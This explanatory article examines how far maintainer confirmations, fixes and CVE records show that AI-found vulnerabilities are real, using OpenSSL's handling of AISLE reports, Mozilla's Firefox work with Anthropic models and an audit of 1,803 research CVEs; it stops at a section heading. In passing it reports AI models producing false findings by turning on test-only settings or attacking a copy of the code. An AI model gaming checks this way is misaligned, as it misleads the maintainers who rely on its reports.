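# Maintainer confirmation and accepted fixes as the test of whether AI-found vulnerabilities are real

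## What maintainers do with a security report, and what each step shows

Open-source software has source code that anyone may read, copy and change. Browsers, phones and web servers depend on it heavily, so a flaw in one widely used project can expose millions of machines. People used to find such flaws by reading code or running automated testing tools, and AI language models now find them too. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which looks after projects such as the data-centre system Kubernetes, has warned that non-experts can now find real vulnerabilities with minimal effort, and can just as easily produce convincing but wrong reports.

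Someone has to check an AI system's vulnerability report, usually by sending it to the software's maintainers and seeing how they respond. They may reply, agree that the flaw is real, change the code, publish a warning or enter the flaw in a public catalogue. AI companies and academic researchers count these responses and cite the totals as evidence that their tools work. But the responses commit maintainers to very different things. A maintainer who replies "Thanks, we'll take a look" hasn't agreed that the flaw is real, while a project that publishes a security advisory is stating publicly that its users were at risk.

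### Who the maintainers are

A maintainer is a person with authority to accept changes to an open-source project and answer its security reports. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, describes maintainers in its *Guidance for Security Researchers to Coordinate Vulnerability Disclosures with Open Source Software* as people, often software engineers, who can write to the main copy of the code and control what goes into a release. Groups of one or two people develop most open-source code. Many of them are volunteers, and nobody guarantees that they will provide security support. A few large projects have dedicated security teams.

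"The maintainers confirmed it" can thus mean that a staffed team reproduced the attack, or that one person read the code after work and found the report plausible. Either way, the work is considerable. *Securing Open Source in the Age of AI* (Aniszczyk, Wheeler and Robinson, 2026) puts the time to review a single vulnerability report at one to eight hours. At that rate, one person would need two and a half to twenty full working weeks to review a hundred reports.

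### Bugs, vulnerabilities and threat models

A bug is a mistake that makes a program do something its developers did not intend. Only some bugs are useful to an attacker. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) Program runs the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. Its *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) define a vulnerability as a weakness that someone can exploit to damage confidentiality, integrity or availability. This means an attacker can read or alter what they should not, or stop the software from working. The definition also covers conditions that break a security policy, even one the project never wrote down.

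Most disagreements between reporters and maintainers are about that policy. A project's threat model describes which attackers and which uses it undertakes to defend against. In a simple example from CNCF, using a program to do an administrator's work is not a vulnerability if the program already requires administrator rights to run. The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, has a long written threat model. According to the kernel's guidance on security bugs, most of what its security team receives are regular bugs that people misclassified because they did not know that model. Maintainers often call such a bug "just a bug", meaning a real defect that they do not regard as a vulnerability.

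Reporters support their claims with a proof of concept, which is a small program or input file that triggers the flaw. A good one saves the maintainer hours. CNCF's examples of bad AI-written proofs, which do not show that a flaw exists, include some that do not compile and some that never run the application. A model can more easily write code that resembles the target and attack that copy than attack the program itself. CNCF treats an attack on a copy as a hint that the real program may not be vulnerable in practice.

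### The path of a private report

Attackers can read public bug trackers, so reporters normally send security reports privately. The agreed period of secrecy is called an embargo. CNCF's *Handling Vulnerability Reports* (2026), a guide for small and medium projects, advises maintainers to keep the patch private too until they release it, because a reader can guess the flaw from it.

Many projects host their code on GitHub and use its private reporting channel. There, the maintainers and the reporter can discuss the problem in a draft advisory and write the fix in a temporary private copy of the code, as GitHub's *Repository security advisories* explains. GitHub's default report form requires a summary, details, a proof of concept and a statement of impact.

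Maintainers first acknowledge the report. OpenSSF's *Guide to implementing a coordinated vulnerability disclosure process for open source projects* recommends doing this within a day or two, and assumes that they probably won't have assessed the report by then. Next, in triage, someone follows the reporter's steps to try to reproduce the behaviour, and the maintainers decide whether the software is working as intended or the report describes a feature request, a bug or a vulnerability. Only vulnerabilities continue to be handled privately. For a bug, OpenSSF advises closing the security issue and asking the reporter to file it again as an ordinary one.

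If the maintainers confirm the vulnerability, they write and test a fix during the embargo. The embargo's length is negotiable. Google's default deadline is 90 days, and the default at CERT/CC, an American body that coordinates disclosures, is 45. The private mailing list for Linux distributors allows at most 14 days. When the embargo ends, the project releases the fixed version and publishes an advisory, which describes the flaw and the versions it affects.

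The flaw usually also gets a number in the CVE catalogue, which only a CVE numbering authority (CNA) may assign. Some projects are the CNA for their own code, and others ask GitHub, which usually reviews a request within 72 hours. MITRE, which administers the catalogue, takes requests for software that no other CNA covers. A project can reserve the number early and leave the record empty until the flaw becomes public.

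"GitHub advisory" can mean either an advisory that maintainers write and publish in their own repository or an entry in GitHub's global database, and counts of advisories should separate the two. According to GitHub's *Global security advisories*, the database's unreviewed entries come automatically from the US government's National Vulnerability Database. Help Net Security's *In GitHub's advisory pipeline, some advisories move faster than others* covers a study of 288,604 advisories from 2019 to 2025, of which about 8 per cent had completed GitHub's review. An entry in the global database is not evidence that a maintainer confirmed the vulnerability.

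### A ladder of evidence

Whether an AI system's finding is real involves four questions: does the behaviour occur, is it a defect, is it a security matter, and was it previously unknown? The steps in handling a report roughly build on one another, and the table shows what each step establishes about these questions. "Open" means that the step doesn't help answer the question.

| Step | Does it occur? | Is it a defect? | Is it a security matter? | Was it unknown? |
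|---|---|---|---|---|
| A maintainer replies | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| A maintainer reproduces the behaviour | Yes | Open | Open | Open |
| The maintainers merge a fix | Probably | Probably | Open | Open |
| A maintainer confirms a vulnerability | Probably | Yes | Yes, under the project's threat model | Open |
| The project publishes an advisory | Probably | Yes | Yes, under the project's threat model | Probably, if it credits the finder |
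| An outside CNA publishes a CVE record | Open | Open | Open | Open |

Of these, whether a flaw was previously unknown is the hardest to settle from outside. Aniszczyk and colleagues point out that a dozen people with the same AI tools may find the same problem at about the same time, and that the project may already have a private report and a patch on the way. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Merges New Linux Kernel Security Bug Guidelines* describes kernel guidance that people should typically discuss AI-found issues in public, since several researchers may find them at the same time. A duplicate can correctly report a real vulnerability and so provide some evidence of the tool's ability, but it gives the project no new information. If the earlier report was public, it may also have been in the model's training data.

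### One byte past the buffer

In an invented example, a program reads a small file format in which each file carries a name. The parser, which is the part of the program that interprets the file, copies the name into a buffer (a reserved stretch of memory). It then reads the next byte to see whether the name has ended. If the name fills the buffer exactly, that byte lies outside the buffer. Usually nothing happens, because the byte still belongs to the same program. Occasionally it lies in memory that the program isn't allowed to read, and the operating system shuts the program down.

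An AI system finds a missing check in a program and writes a short file that triggers the flaw. It runs the program on that file under a memory checker, a tool that halts at the first illegal read and prints the line of code responsible. A person sends the result to the project, and the maintainer replies with thanks the same evening. That reply gives no new information about the flaw.

Two days later, the maintainer opens the file under the same checker and sees the same halt, which confirms the behaviour. The maintainer also agrees that it is a defect, since a program should not read memory outside its buffer, regardless of what happens next. The fix adds one comparison. Merging it takes a few minutes, less than arguing about it would, and some maintainers would merge it without running the proof of concept. A fix merged as a precaution, or to end the discussion, is a defensive fix. It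 looks the same as any other fix in the code history. An evaluator can infer from the merge alone only that someone with authority thought the check improved the code.

Maintainers also decide whether the bug is a security matter. Suppose the parser belongs to a command-line tool that programmers use to inspect files on their own machines. GNU Binutils includes such tools, along with others for building programs. Under its *Binutils Security Process*, bugs in the inspection tools do not count as security bugs, and the tools are meant for trustworthy input. Anyone opening a suspicious file should use a sandbox, which limits what the program can reach. A reporter who relies on a crafted file has to show that it breaks a trust boundary, for example by running code as another user, and one stray byte does not show that. A project with this policy would merge the fix in public, treat the flaw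 as an ordinary bug and publish no advisory.

If the same parser is in a library that reads data from servers on the internet, a stranger may choose the bytes it parses, and the program that crashes may be serving thousands of people. The library's maintainers could reasonably issue an advisory for loss of availability.

A real case closely resembles the invented one. Google Big Sleep, an AI system for finding vulnerabilities, reported a fault in how curl, a program and library for transferring data over networks, compared cookie paths. curl's advisory is *Out of bounds read for cookie path* (2025). The path was stored in a one-byte memory allocation, and curl read past the end of it, according to OSV's *CURL-CVE-2025-9086*. Stenberg (2025), a notice from curl's lead developer, dates the report to 11 August 2025, a warning to Linux distributors to 5 September, and the fixed release and advisory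 to 10 September. curl reserved the CVE number on 16 August, according to OpenCVE's *Out of bounds read for cookie path* (2025).

curl's case was somewhat stronger than the invented one. The stray byte could crash the program, but it could also tip the comparison the wrong way and let an unencrypted site overwrite a cookie that belonged to the encrypted one. That is damage to integrity. If the invented parser merely glanced at the byte and threw it away, even a network library might call it just a bug, and the CVE rules would support that: CNAs should not treat behaviour without a security impact as a vulnerability.

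Agreeing that a flaw is a vulnerability also doesn't settle how serious it is. curl rated CVE-2025-9086 Low, but the general catalogue entry, which OSV's *CVE-2025-9086* (2025) reproduces, gives it a score of 7.5 (High).

The Linux kernel's developers would disagree with both projects for their own reasons. The kernel's threat model excludes small data leaks when the attacker cannot choose what is leaked, and bugs triggered by mounting a maliciously crafted file system, because mounting requires administrator privileges. The developers still want to hear about such problems and fix them as regular bugs where they reasonably can. A tally of confirmed vulnerabilities would therefore count the same correct observation by an AI system as a success at one project and a failure at another.

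A CVE record may not resolve the difference. When the project is its own CNA, as curl is, the record repeats the project's verdict. When it has no CNA, the reporter can go straight to an outside one such as MITRE. Schloegel, Klischies and colleagues write in *Confusing Value with Enumeration* that these outside CNAs assign numbers "with little to no verification". The file-inspection tool's one-byte read could get a CVE record this way even after the tool's maintainers had called it just a bug. The maintainers could then contest the record, which can be marked "disputed", or "rejected" if their objection prevails.

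The CVE Program's rules also favor treating a reported flaw as a vulnerability. If a supplier decides that its product has a vulnerability, CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) should agree. There is no equivalent rule for when a supplier decides that it doesn't, and the reporter may dispute that decision. A CNA that cannot decide after a good-faith effort should err on the side of assigning a CVE number.

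### Why evaluators turned to maintainers

There are other ways to test an AI system that hunts for flaws. Testers can give it old code whose vulnerabilities are already public and count how many it finds. But developers train their models on open-source code, as Aniszczyk and colleagues note, and the training data may include the repaired version or the advisory, so the model might be reproducing an answer it was trained on. Testers can also plant new flaws, but these may not resemble the ones programmers make by accident. Or the company's own staff can grade the findings, but then the people who built the tool are also judging it.

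A report to a working project avoids much of this. The target is live code that people use, and if the flaw is new, no training set contains the answer. The maintainers who judge the report did not build the tool, have no stake in it, and know the software better than almost anyone else. The design is good but has two weaknesses. First, few of the steps in handling a report establish that the flaw was new. Second, maintainers have their own stakes in the verdict. Schloegel and colleagues treat maintainers as the authority on whether a flaw deserves a CVE number, but acknowledge that a maintainer may withhold one by mistake or to protect the project's reputation.

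### Three ways the verdict can fail

A false acceptance occurs when a maintainer confirms something that is not a vulnerability. This can happen when a busy volunteer trusts a fluent report with a proof of concept that attacks a copy of the code. A false rejection occurs when a maintainer rejects a real vulnerability, which may happen because they misread the report or don't see how an attacker would reach the faulty line. OpenSSF advises projects to explain why they consider software to be working as intended, partly because the team may have misunderstood the reporter.

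Non-response means the maintainer has given no verdict. *A Mixed-Methods Study of Open-Source Software Maintainers* (2024) drew on a survey of 80 maintainers and interviews with 22. Some of them ignored vulnerability reports altogether, although their projects had been vulnerable before. Other reports wait in a queue, and CNCF tells reporters not to expect prompt action on a report without a proof of concept. Silence is weak evidence of whether the flaw is real, so an evaluator who counts it as a rejection is guessing.

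Both kinds of error depend on a standard for what counts as a vulnerability, and at least two standards apply to the one-byte read. The refusal is correct under the file-inspection tool's threat model, but a crash is still a real danger to a company that runs the tool on strangers' files on its servers. It seems fairest to judge a refusal by the threat model the project had published when the report arrived, and to count the company's case as a disagreement about scope.

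Sensitivity and specificity, two measures of a medical test's reliability, can also be applied to maintainers' decisions. Sensitivity is the share of true vulnerabilities that maintainers confirm, so it is low when they falsely reject many reports. Specificity is the share of reports describing no vulnerability that they turn down, and many false acceptances make it low. Non-response complicates both measures, as invented figures for a batch of 100 reports show.

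| What the report describes | Confirmed | Refused | No verdict | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A vulnerability | 30 | 4 | 6 | 40 |
| Something else | 3 | 43 | 14 | 60 |

Among the reports that received a verdict, sensitivity is 30 out of 34, or 88 per cent, and specificity is 43 out of 46, or 93 per cent. If the six unanswered vulnerabilities count as misses, sensitivity drops to 75 per cent. The confirmation rate, which is confirmed vulnerabilities divided by reports, is 33 per cent for all reports sent and 41 per cent for those that received a verdict. Each figure is correct, but readers need to know which reports the evaluator counted before they can compare it with figures from other evaluations.

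The reliability of a single confirmation depends on the tool as well as the maintainers. In the table, 30 of the 33 confirmed reports, or 91 per cent, are correct. Suppose that a less accurate AI system reports the same 40 vulnerabilities along with 960 mistaken ones, and that the maintainers confirm each kind of report at the same rate as before. They would confirm 30 true reports and 48 mistaken ones, so only 38 per cent of the confirmed reports would be correct.

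With real reports, an evaluator can often count the confirmations and refusals but cannot tell which row each report belongs in. Sorting the reports requires a further check, such as an attack that works against the program as users run it, or a review by an outside security firm.

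## OpenSSL and Firefox: projects with staff to judge what AI finds

Much of the internet's traffic depends on OpenSSL, a library that programs use to encrypt their connections. On 27 January 2026 the project announced twelve vulnerabilities and released fixes for them. AISLE, a company that sells an AI system for finding and repairing security flaws, had reported all twelve. OpenSSL has paid engineers, a security team and a written threat model, so its judgments should be among the most reliable that an open-source project can give. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, also has a large professional staff. In 2026 it judged reports from the developer of an AI model, then began running that developer's models itself.

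### The argument for maintainers as ground truth

In AISLE's *AI found 12 of 12 OpenSSL zero-days*, published on the day of the release, co-founder Stanislav Fort argued for trusting maintainers' verdicts. Fort uses "zero-day" to mean a vulnerability that the maintainers did not know about when they received the report. AISLE had found no reliable benchmark at the level it wanted, so it tested its system on live software and let the maintainers decide which findings counted.

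Fort writes that when maintainers like OpenSSL's accept a vulnerability, patch it, give it a CVE number and publicly credit the reporter, that is "as close to ground truth as security research gets". Fort gives three reasons. The maintainers are strict, because they fix many reported problems quietly or reject them, and reserve CVE numbers for what they consider important. They also have many incentives to say no. And they are external to AISLE, so AISLE is not grading its own work.

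AISLE has a commercial interest in this conclusion. In *AISLE Discovers 20 OpenSSL Zero-Days in 6 Months*, Fort presents the OpenSSL results as proof of what the company's product can do and invites organisations to get in touch. Another AISLE post gives one flaw from April 2026 a score of 9.1 out of 10 on a general scoring system, although OpenSSL had rated the same flaw Low. Readers don't have to rely on AISLE for most of the facts about January, because OpenSSL published its own account of each flaw.

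### What OpenSSL did with the twelve reports

Tomáš Mráz is the chief technology officer of the OpenSSL Foundation, one of the two organisations responsible for the library. In *OpenSSL Security Advisory*, Mráz (2026) rates one of the flaws High, one Moderate and ten Low, and usually explains the rating.

The high-severity flaw was in the code that reads messages in CMS, a format for signed or encrypted data such as secure email. OpenSSL copied a value from the message into a fixed-size buffer without checking that it would fit. An attacker could send an oversized value and overwrite the memory beyond the buffer, which might crash the program or let the attacker run code on the machine. OpenSSL copied the value before authenticating the message, so the attacker needed no valid key.

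The Moderate flaw was also a buffer overflow, in the code that reads PKCS#12 files. People normally use these files to store their own private keys and seldom accept them from strangers, so OpenSSL rated the flaw lower. A researcher at another company, Metadust, independently reported it 33 days after AISLE did.

Some of the low-severity flaws would affect very few people. One crashed programs that called a particular function while using QUIC, a newer network protocol, and OpenSSL noted that few applications do this. Another let a malicious file make OpenSSL write one zero byte just before a buffer. In a third, a command-line tool for signing files signed only the first 16 megabytes of longer files when using some signature methods, but reported success. Someone could then alter the rest of the file without the same tool detecting the change.

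AISLE's researchers wrote four of the twelve fixes alone and a fifth with an OpenSSL developer. Other people wrote the remaining seven, including the fixes for the High and Moderate flaws. Those seven are better evidence that someone besides the finder understood the problem, since a maintainer can merge a finished patch after a fairly quick look. However, AISLE had sent proposed patches with its reports, and it says they informed OpenSSL's fixes when OpenSSL did not adopt them directly.

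OpenSSL also merged fixes for AISLE findings that never received a CVE number. Fort lists four from 2025, and AISLE's company post reports six. They include a double free, in which a program releases the same memory twice, and a tool that sometimes failed to set the proper permissions on files containing private keys. By AISLE's account, the maintainers fixed these problems before any release included the faulty code. A count of CVEs leaves out such findings, although preventing a vulnerability from shipping is arguably more useful than repairing it years later.

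The advisory credits AISLE's researchers by name. OpenSSL could establish that the flaws were real, but it could not tell from a report how much of the work the AI had done. The only evidence of that is AISLE's own description. According to Fort, the system scans the code, analyses and triages what it finds, and writes and checks patches, while people choose the targets and supervise. Fort says people also review the reports and fixes for prominent projects such as OpenSSL before sending them, but that this review rarely changes anything. But if the reviewers occasionally remove a bad report, OpenSSL's decisions reflect their work as well as the AI's.

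### How strict, how reluctant and how separate

OpenSSL judges vulnerability reports strictly in some respects. Its *Security Policy* assigns triage to a Security Response Team, whose members come from both OpenSSL organisations and from outside developers with commit rights. The policy excludes some classes of attack, such as those that require physical access to the hardware or only crash OpenSSL's command-line program. The project may still add protections against an excluded attack, but it will not issue a CVE for them.

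OpenSSL assigns CVE numbers even to flaws it rates Low, a category that includes flaws an attacker can use only if several unlikely conditions hold. Ten of AISLE's twelve findings were rated Low. An OpenSSL CVE shows that a flaw falls within the project's threat model, but the severity rating is a better guide to how much the flaw matters.

The scope of OpenSSL's security policy also changes. In June 2026, *Address some of the issues with the security policy* (Mráz, 2026) clarified the threat model and adjusted the severity levels. The current policy excludes cases where an application misuses a function by exposing it to attacker-controlled data that OpenSSL never meant it to handle. One of January's Low-severity flaws seems close to this line, because OpenSSL considered the affected component unlikely to handle such data. The team might decide a similar report differently today, and under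 the policy, older CVEs do not override the current rules.

In *AI is Finding More Vulnerabilities But Open Source Needs More People* (2026), Matt Caswell, the OpenSSL Foundation's executive director, counts a little over 400 vulnerability reports from all reporters in twelve months. Of these, 43, or about one in ten, led to a published CVE. That rate depends on what people send as well as on how OpenSSL judges it, and the monthly number of reports and enquiries had risen from about nine in 2025 to as many as 70. Caswell notes that a report may be wrong, may describe something already understood, or may be technically correct with little effect on security, but there is no breakdown of the other 360 or so.

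Duplicates probably lower the rate further, since a flaw normally gets one CVE number however many people report it. In OpenSSL's April 2026 release, a single CVE covered a flaw reported by AISLE and by researchers at Tencent, Seoul National University and the security company Praetorian.

Fort's second premise, that the maintainers would rather refuse, also needs qualifying. A CVE does create work, because developers have to fix every supported version of the library and, for the more serious flaws, notify makers of operating systems in advance. But refusing a report takes work too. Caswell writes that showing a bug can't be exploited is often harder than confirming that it can. If the fix is a few lines long, an engineer may find it easier to accept a doubtful report as Low severity than to prove it wrong. OpenSSL's developers also have good reason to fear refusing a real vulnerability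 after Heartbleed, a flaw discovered in 2014 that let attackers read the memory of servers across the internet.

To the extent that Fort is right about the incentives, acceptances become more credible and refusals less so. An evaluator who uses this argument to support the twelve successes should therefore be slow to count OpenSSL's refusals as errors by the AI.

The third premise, that the maintainers are separate from the tool, was stronger in January than it is now. They already knew AISLE as a reporter by then, since it had found three of the four vulnerabilities that OpenSSL announced in autumn 2025. But the OpenSSL Foundation adopted the company's tool only after the January release, according to a customer story from AISLE. Maintainers can now tag the tool in the discussion of a pull request (a proposed code change), and it will look for flaws and suggest fixes. The Foundation thanks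 AISLE in *Our Supporters* for this access as in-kind support. Caswell and Mráz both praise the product in the customer story.

By the time Fort wrote about the April release, in which AISLE had found five of seven vulnerabilities, OpenSSL was judging reports from a company whose product it used for free. Nothing suggests that this changed any verdict. OpenSSL also receives a code-analysis service from Black Duck and computing facilities from IBM, and a foundation with seven engineers has good reason to accept help. Researchers outside AISLE independently reported three of the five flaws, which helps address the concern about OpenSSL's judgment. One of them, Alex Gaynor of Anthropic, reported a flaw 63 days after AISLE did.

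### The number that nobody has published

Neither AISLE nor OpenSSL appears to have published how many of AISLE's reports OpenSSL rejected. Two talks at OpenSSL's conference in October 2026 were on related topics, but their published abstracts contain no figures. Pocs (2026), in *re urgent eight critical 0 day vulnerabilities in openssl*, promised statistics on security reports, and Mráz (2026), in *the security response process of the openssl library*, promised to discuss the effect of AI-generated reports.

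"Twelve out of twelve" is AISLE's share of the vulnerabilities in one release, which compares AISLE with everyone else who was looking. It does not give the missing number, AISLE's accuracy, which depends on how many reports the company sent OpenSSL to obtain those twelve CVEs. If it sent 15, 80 per cent of its reports succeeded. If it sent 120, the rate was 10 per cent, about the same as for OpenSSL's reporters in general, and the maintainers had to read 108 reports that led to no CVE.

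The total number of reports also affects how far to trust the twelve confirmations, because each mistaken report could be wrongly accepted. If OpenSSL wrongly confirmed 2 per cent of mistaken reports, 108 of them would produce about two false confirmations, while three would most likely produce none. Readers can reduce this doubt by checking each flaw, because the advisory explains the fault and lists the affected versions, and the code is public. It would be hard to argue that the flaw rated High was not a vulnerability.

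The twelve vulnerabilities do show that AISLE's system, with people supervising it, can find new flaws in code that experts have examined for decades. According to Fort, three of them date from 1998 to 2000. However, one reader of Fort's post replied that OpenSSL's code is in a poor state, and passed on a comment that none of the twelve affect BoringSSL, Google's own version of the library. If so, the flaws may have been easier to find than OpenSSL's fame would suggest, though its users were still exposed to them.

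### Firefox 148: Anthropic reports and Mozilla judges

The total for the first batch of Firefox findings is public. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Anthropic tested the company's model Claude Opus 4.6 on the browser. The team first asked the model to reproduce old Firefox vulnerabilities. It reproduced many, but some might have been in its training data, so the team then tested it on the current code.

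They started with the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript, the programs that websites send to a browser. After twenty minutes the model reported a use-after-free, a flaw in which software keeps using memory it has already released. One researcher reproduced it in the latest release of Firefox, and two colleagues then did the same. The team filed a report in Mozilla's bug tracker, with a patch Claude had written.

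By then the model had found fifty more inputs that crashed the program. A Mozilla researcher got in touch and encouraged Anthropic to send everything in bulk. Anthropic did not need to validate each crash first or be confident that it mattered for security. The team eventually scanned nearly 6,000 files and sent 112 unique reports.

Mozilla's engineers checked the reports by running the small test cases that came with them. According to Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic's Red Team*, these let the security team reproduce each problem quickly, and developers began merging fixes within hours. Mozilla issued 22 CVEs and rated 14 of the bugs high severity. It counted 90 other bugs and had fixed most of them by the time of the post. Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026) describes these as non-security problems, such as crashes and logic errors.

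The confirmation rate for vulnerabilities was therefore 22 out of 112, or about 20 per cent. That would be a poor result if Anthropic had presented every report as a vulnerability, but Mozilla had asked for crashes of unknown importance. The 22 vulnerabilities and 90 other bugs account for the whole batch, so nearly all the reports seem to have been correct as reports of defects.

Mozilla also helped Anthropic work out which findings deserved a report, which saved effort on both sides. The figures therefore come from a model whose operators were getting advice from the organization that judged their reports. An outsider with no such relationship might do worse.

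### Firefox 150: Mozilla runs the model

After fixing the first set of bugs from Anthropic, Mozilla built its own system for finding bugs, which its engineers describe in *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (May 2026). Mozilla had used an early version of Mythos Preview, a newer Anthropic model, to find 271 of the bugs it fixed in Firefox 150.

Mozilla had previously asked language models, including GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5, to read risky code and point out vulnerabilities, but the models raised too many false alarms to be practical on a large scale. In its new system, Mozilla assigns the model one file at a time on a temporary virtual machine, tells it that the file contains a bug, and asks it to find the bug and build a test case. The model can run the test case and discard any suspected bug it cannot reproduce. Staff then put the remaining findings through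 Mozilla's usual process for security bugs, removing duplicates, triaging the rest, and writing and testing fixes.

Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 bugs sec-high, 80 sec-moderate and 11 sec-low. An attacker can trigger a sec-high bug through normal behaviour, such as visiting a web page. A sec-moderate bug would be just as serious if it didn't also require the victim to take unusual and complicated steps. Sec-low covers annoyances that are far from harming the user, such as a crash that an attacker cannot exploit. *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Mozilla's April announcement, which calls all 271 bugs "vulnerabilities", though that word is arguably too strong for the 11 rated sec-low.

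Mozilla's engineers normally rate a bug sec-high based on the kind of crash, without first building an attack. If AddressSanitizer, a memory checker, reports a use-after-free or an access outside a buffer, they assume that someone could exploit it with enough effort. This keeps them from dismissing a dangerous bug because nobody on the staff could see how to attack it, and it leaves more time for repairs.

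A bug can therefore be rated sec-high even if nobody ever manages to exploit it. Anthropic asked Opus 4.6 to attack Firefox through the bugs from the earlier batch, running several hundred attempts at a cost of about $4,000 with some of the browser's protections switched off. The model succeeded with only two of the bugs. This mostly measures the limits of one model, and a skilled attacker might have done better. In most cases an attacker would also need to combine several bugs, because Firefox runs each website's code in a sandbox.

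Some of the 2026 findings are ways to escape that sandbox. To demonstrate one, the model is allowed to alter Firefox's source code, as long as the altered part runs only inside the sandbox. This simulates an attacker who has already taken control there. Unlike the worthless proofs of concept that attack a modified copy of a program, these demonstrations attack code outside the sandbox, which remains unmodified. Mozilla has similar rules for outside researchers who apply for its bug bounties.

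Mozilla gives a separate CVE to each vulnerability that an outsider reports, but groups those that its own staff find. So when Anthropic ran the model, its 22 findings received 22 CVEs, while the 271 findings from Mozilla's own run, fixed in Firefox 150, shared three. Those three CVEs cover 154, 55 and 107 bugs. The total of 316 is higher than 271 because it includes bugs that Mozilla found in other ways, such as by fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of unexpected inputs. Comparing AI systems by counting CVEs would therefore make the 22 findings look like the larger result.

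Group records also contain less information about each bug. In an advisory for the later Firefox 152, Mozilla (2026) says that some bugs in one such group showed signs of memory corruption and that it presumes some could have been exploited, but it does not say which ones.

### When the finder is also the judge

| | OpenSSL, January 2026 | Firefox 148 | Firefox 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who ran the AI | AISLE | Anthropic | Mozilla |
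| Who judged the findings | OpenSSL | Mozilla | Mozilla |
| Findings submitted | Unpublished | 112 | Unpublished |
| Accepted as security flaws | 12 | 22 | 271 |
| CVE records | 12 | 22 | 3, shared with other bugs |

OpenSSL was the more independent judge. In January it had nothing obvious to gain from AISLE's success, and it had not asked for the reports it was judging. Mozilla chose where to search in Firefox 150, ran the model, rated the results and announced the total. It was also collaborating with the model's maker, which had given it early access. Mozilla's engineers had worked long days on the project, and even if they were completely honest, they could be inclined to see it as a success.

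Mozilla's main reason for confidence is that each finding comes with a test that anyone with the code can run. The tester's hopes do not affect whether Firefox crashes under a memory checker. Mozilla's rating rule also leaves less to personal judgement than OpenSSL's assessment of how likely an attack is. More than 100 people contributed code to fix the bugs, and others triaged reports and tested the fixes. Developers would probably notice if a bug they were trying to fix did not exist.

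The test cases can mislead, however. There were fewer than 15 false positives in total, according to Brian Grinstead, a senior Firefox engineer, in Help Net Security's *What Mozilla learned running an AI security bug hunting pipeline on Firefox*. Most arose because the model had changed some condition to make the bug appear, for example by turning on a setting meant only for testing. Fourteen errors would be about 5 per cent of the findings when compared with the 271 bugs in Firefox 150 alone. Grinstead's count covers only the errors that Mozilla noticed.

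Outsiders can check little of this so far. Mozilla usually keeps detailed reports private for several months after a fix, to protect people who are slow to update. It published twelve recent reports early, choosing them from different parts of the browser by what it calls a somewhat arbitrary process. They show that the model can find intricate bugs, including one 20 years old. Because Mozilla picked them, they cannot show how good the typical finding is. Outside engineers could estimate that by rerunning the tests for a random sample of the 271.

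Using AI to help judge findings also affects how independent the maintainers' verdicts are. In the published accounts, people at both projects still make the decisions. OpenSSL's maintainers use AISLE's tool on proposed code changes, and neither they nor AISLE mentions using it to triage vulnerability reports. At Mozilla, the model discards findings it cannot reproduce and describes the impact of the rest, so engineers start triage with the model's explanation of why a bug matters.

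Reproducing a crash is fairly safe to automate, since the memory checker's result does not depend on the model's judgment. Automation is riskier for questions that require reading and argument, such as whether an attacker could ever control a certain input. A model that gets the threat model wrong when writing a report may well make the same mistake when reviewing one. Suppose a tool sends 100 mistaken reports and an independent reviewer wrongly approves 10 of them. A reviewer that repeats the tool's mistake on half of the reports, and is as accurate as the independent reviewer on the rest, will approve about 55, and all of those approvals will look like confirmation.

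Using a different model for the review would help only if the two models make different mistakes, and developers would have to measure whether they do. Maintainers can do more by running each attack against the program as users run it, with no special settings, and by having a person decide the cases that depend on the threat model.

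## An audit of 1,803 CVEs claimed in research papers

Unlike OpenSSL and Mozilla, most open-source projects don't pay engineers to judge vulnerability reports. Academic researchers who build bug-finding tools send reports to projects of every kind. Their papers often list the CVE numbers assigned to the flaws their tools found, as evidence that the flaws were real and that they mattered. In a 2025 USENIX Security paper, Schloegel and colleagues traced how maintainers had responded to 1,803 such CVEs from 304 papers.

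Most of the tools in those papers were not language models. But AI companies and researchers now offer the same kind of evidence for their findings, so the audit is a guide to how much that evidence is worth.

Researchers have a reason to collect CVEs. Schloegel and colleagues also surveyed 103 people who write or review security papers, and 68 per cent of the reviewers said that CVEs improve their impression of a paper. Of all the participants, 54 per cent wrongly believed that someone must verify a bug before it gets a CVE number. But the effect on reviewers may be weaker than they think. Participants read part of an invented abstract, and those who read that a method had found "several CVEs" did not rate its impact significantly higher than those who read "several vulnerabilities".

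### How the researchers traced each CVE

The audit covers papers from 2020 to 2024 at four conferences: USENIX Security, IEEE S&P, ACM CCS and NDSS. It counts only the CVEs that a paper claimed as its own results, excluding those used as test material. Papers claimed an average of 5.9 CVEs and a median of three, and two papers claimed 71 each.

Four researchers with four to six years' experience with vulnerabilities labelled the CVEs. They read each CVE record, followed its links to code repositories and bug trackers, and searched the web if the record contained too little information. At least two researchers independently assessed each CVE. When their labels differed, all four discussed the case until they agreed.

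| Label | What the researchers found | CVEs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | The flaw is gone from the software | 1,135 | 63.0% |
| Confirmed | Maintainers agreed but had not fixed the flaw | 54 | 3.0% |
| Reserved | The CVE record was still empty | 274 | 15.2% |
| Unsupported | Maintainers had not reacted, and the software seemed abandoned | 101 | 5.6% |
| No information | Public sources did not reveal the outcome | 161 | 8.9% |
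| Ignored | Maintainers had not reacted, although the project was active | 26 | 1.4% |
| Opposed | Maintainers disputed the bug or its effect on security | 52 | 2.9% |

The "opposed" label covers two kinds of disagreement. In one case, developers could not reproduce a supposed memory error and the reporter gave them no further evidence, so the report may have been wrong. In another, a vendor objected that the attack worked only if the user installed a malicious app despite Android's warnings. That dispute was about the threat model, and the behaviour could be real. Four of the 304 papers account for 20 of the 52 opposed CVEs, so a few research teams strongly influence this figure.

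Many reports were likely to lead to the second kind of dispute because they contained a tool's output but no explanation of how anyone could attack the system. For example, CVE-2020-28435 describes a JavaScript library's "execute" function, which is meant to run commands, as passing them to the operating system without checking them.

### From 66 to 96 per cent

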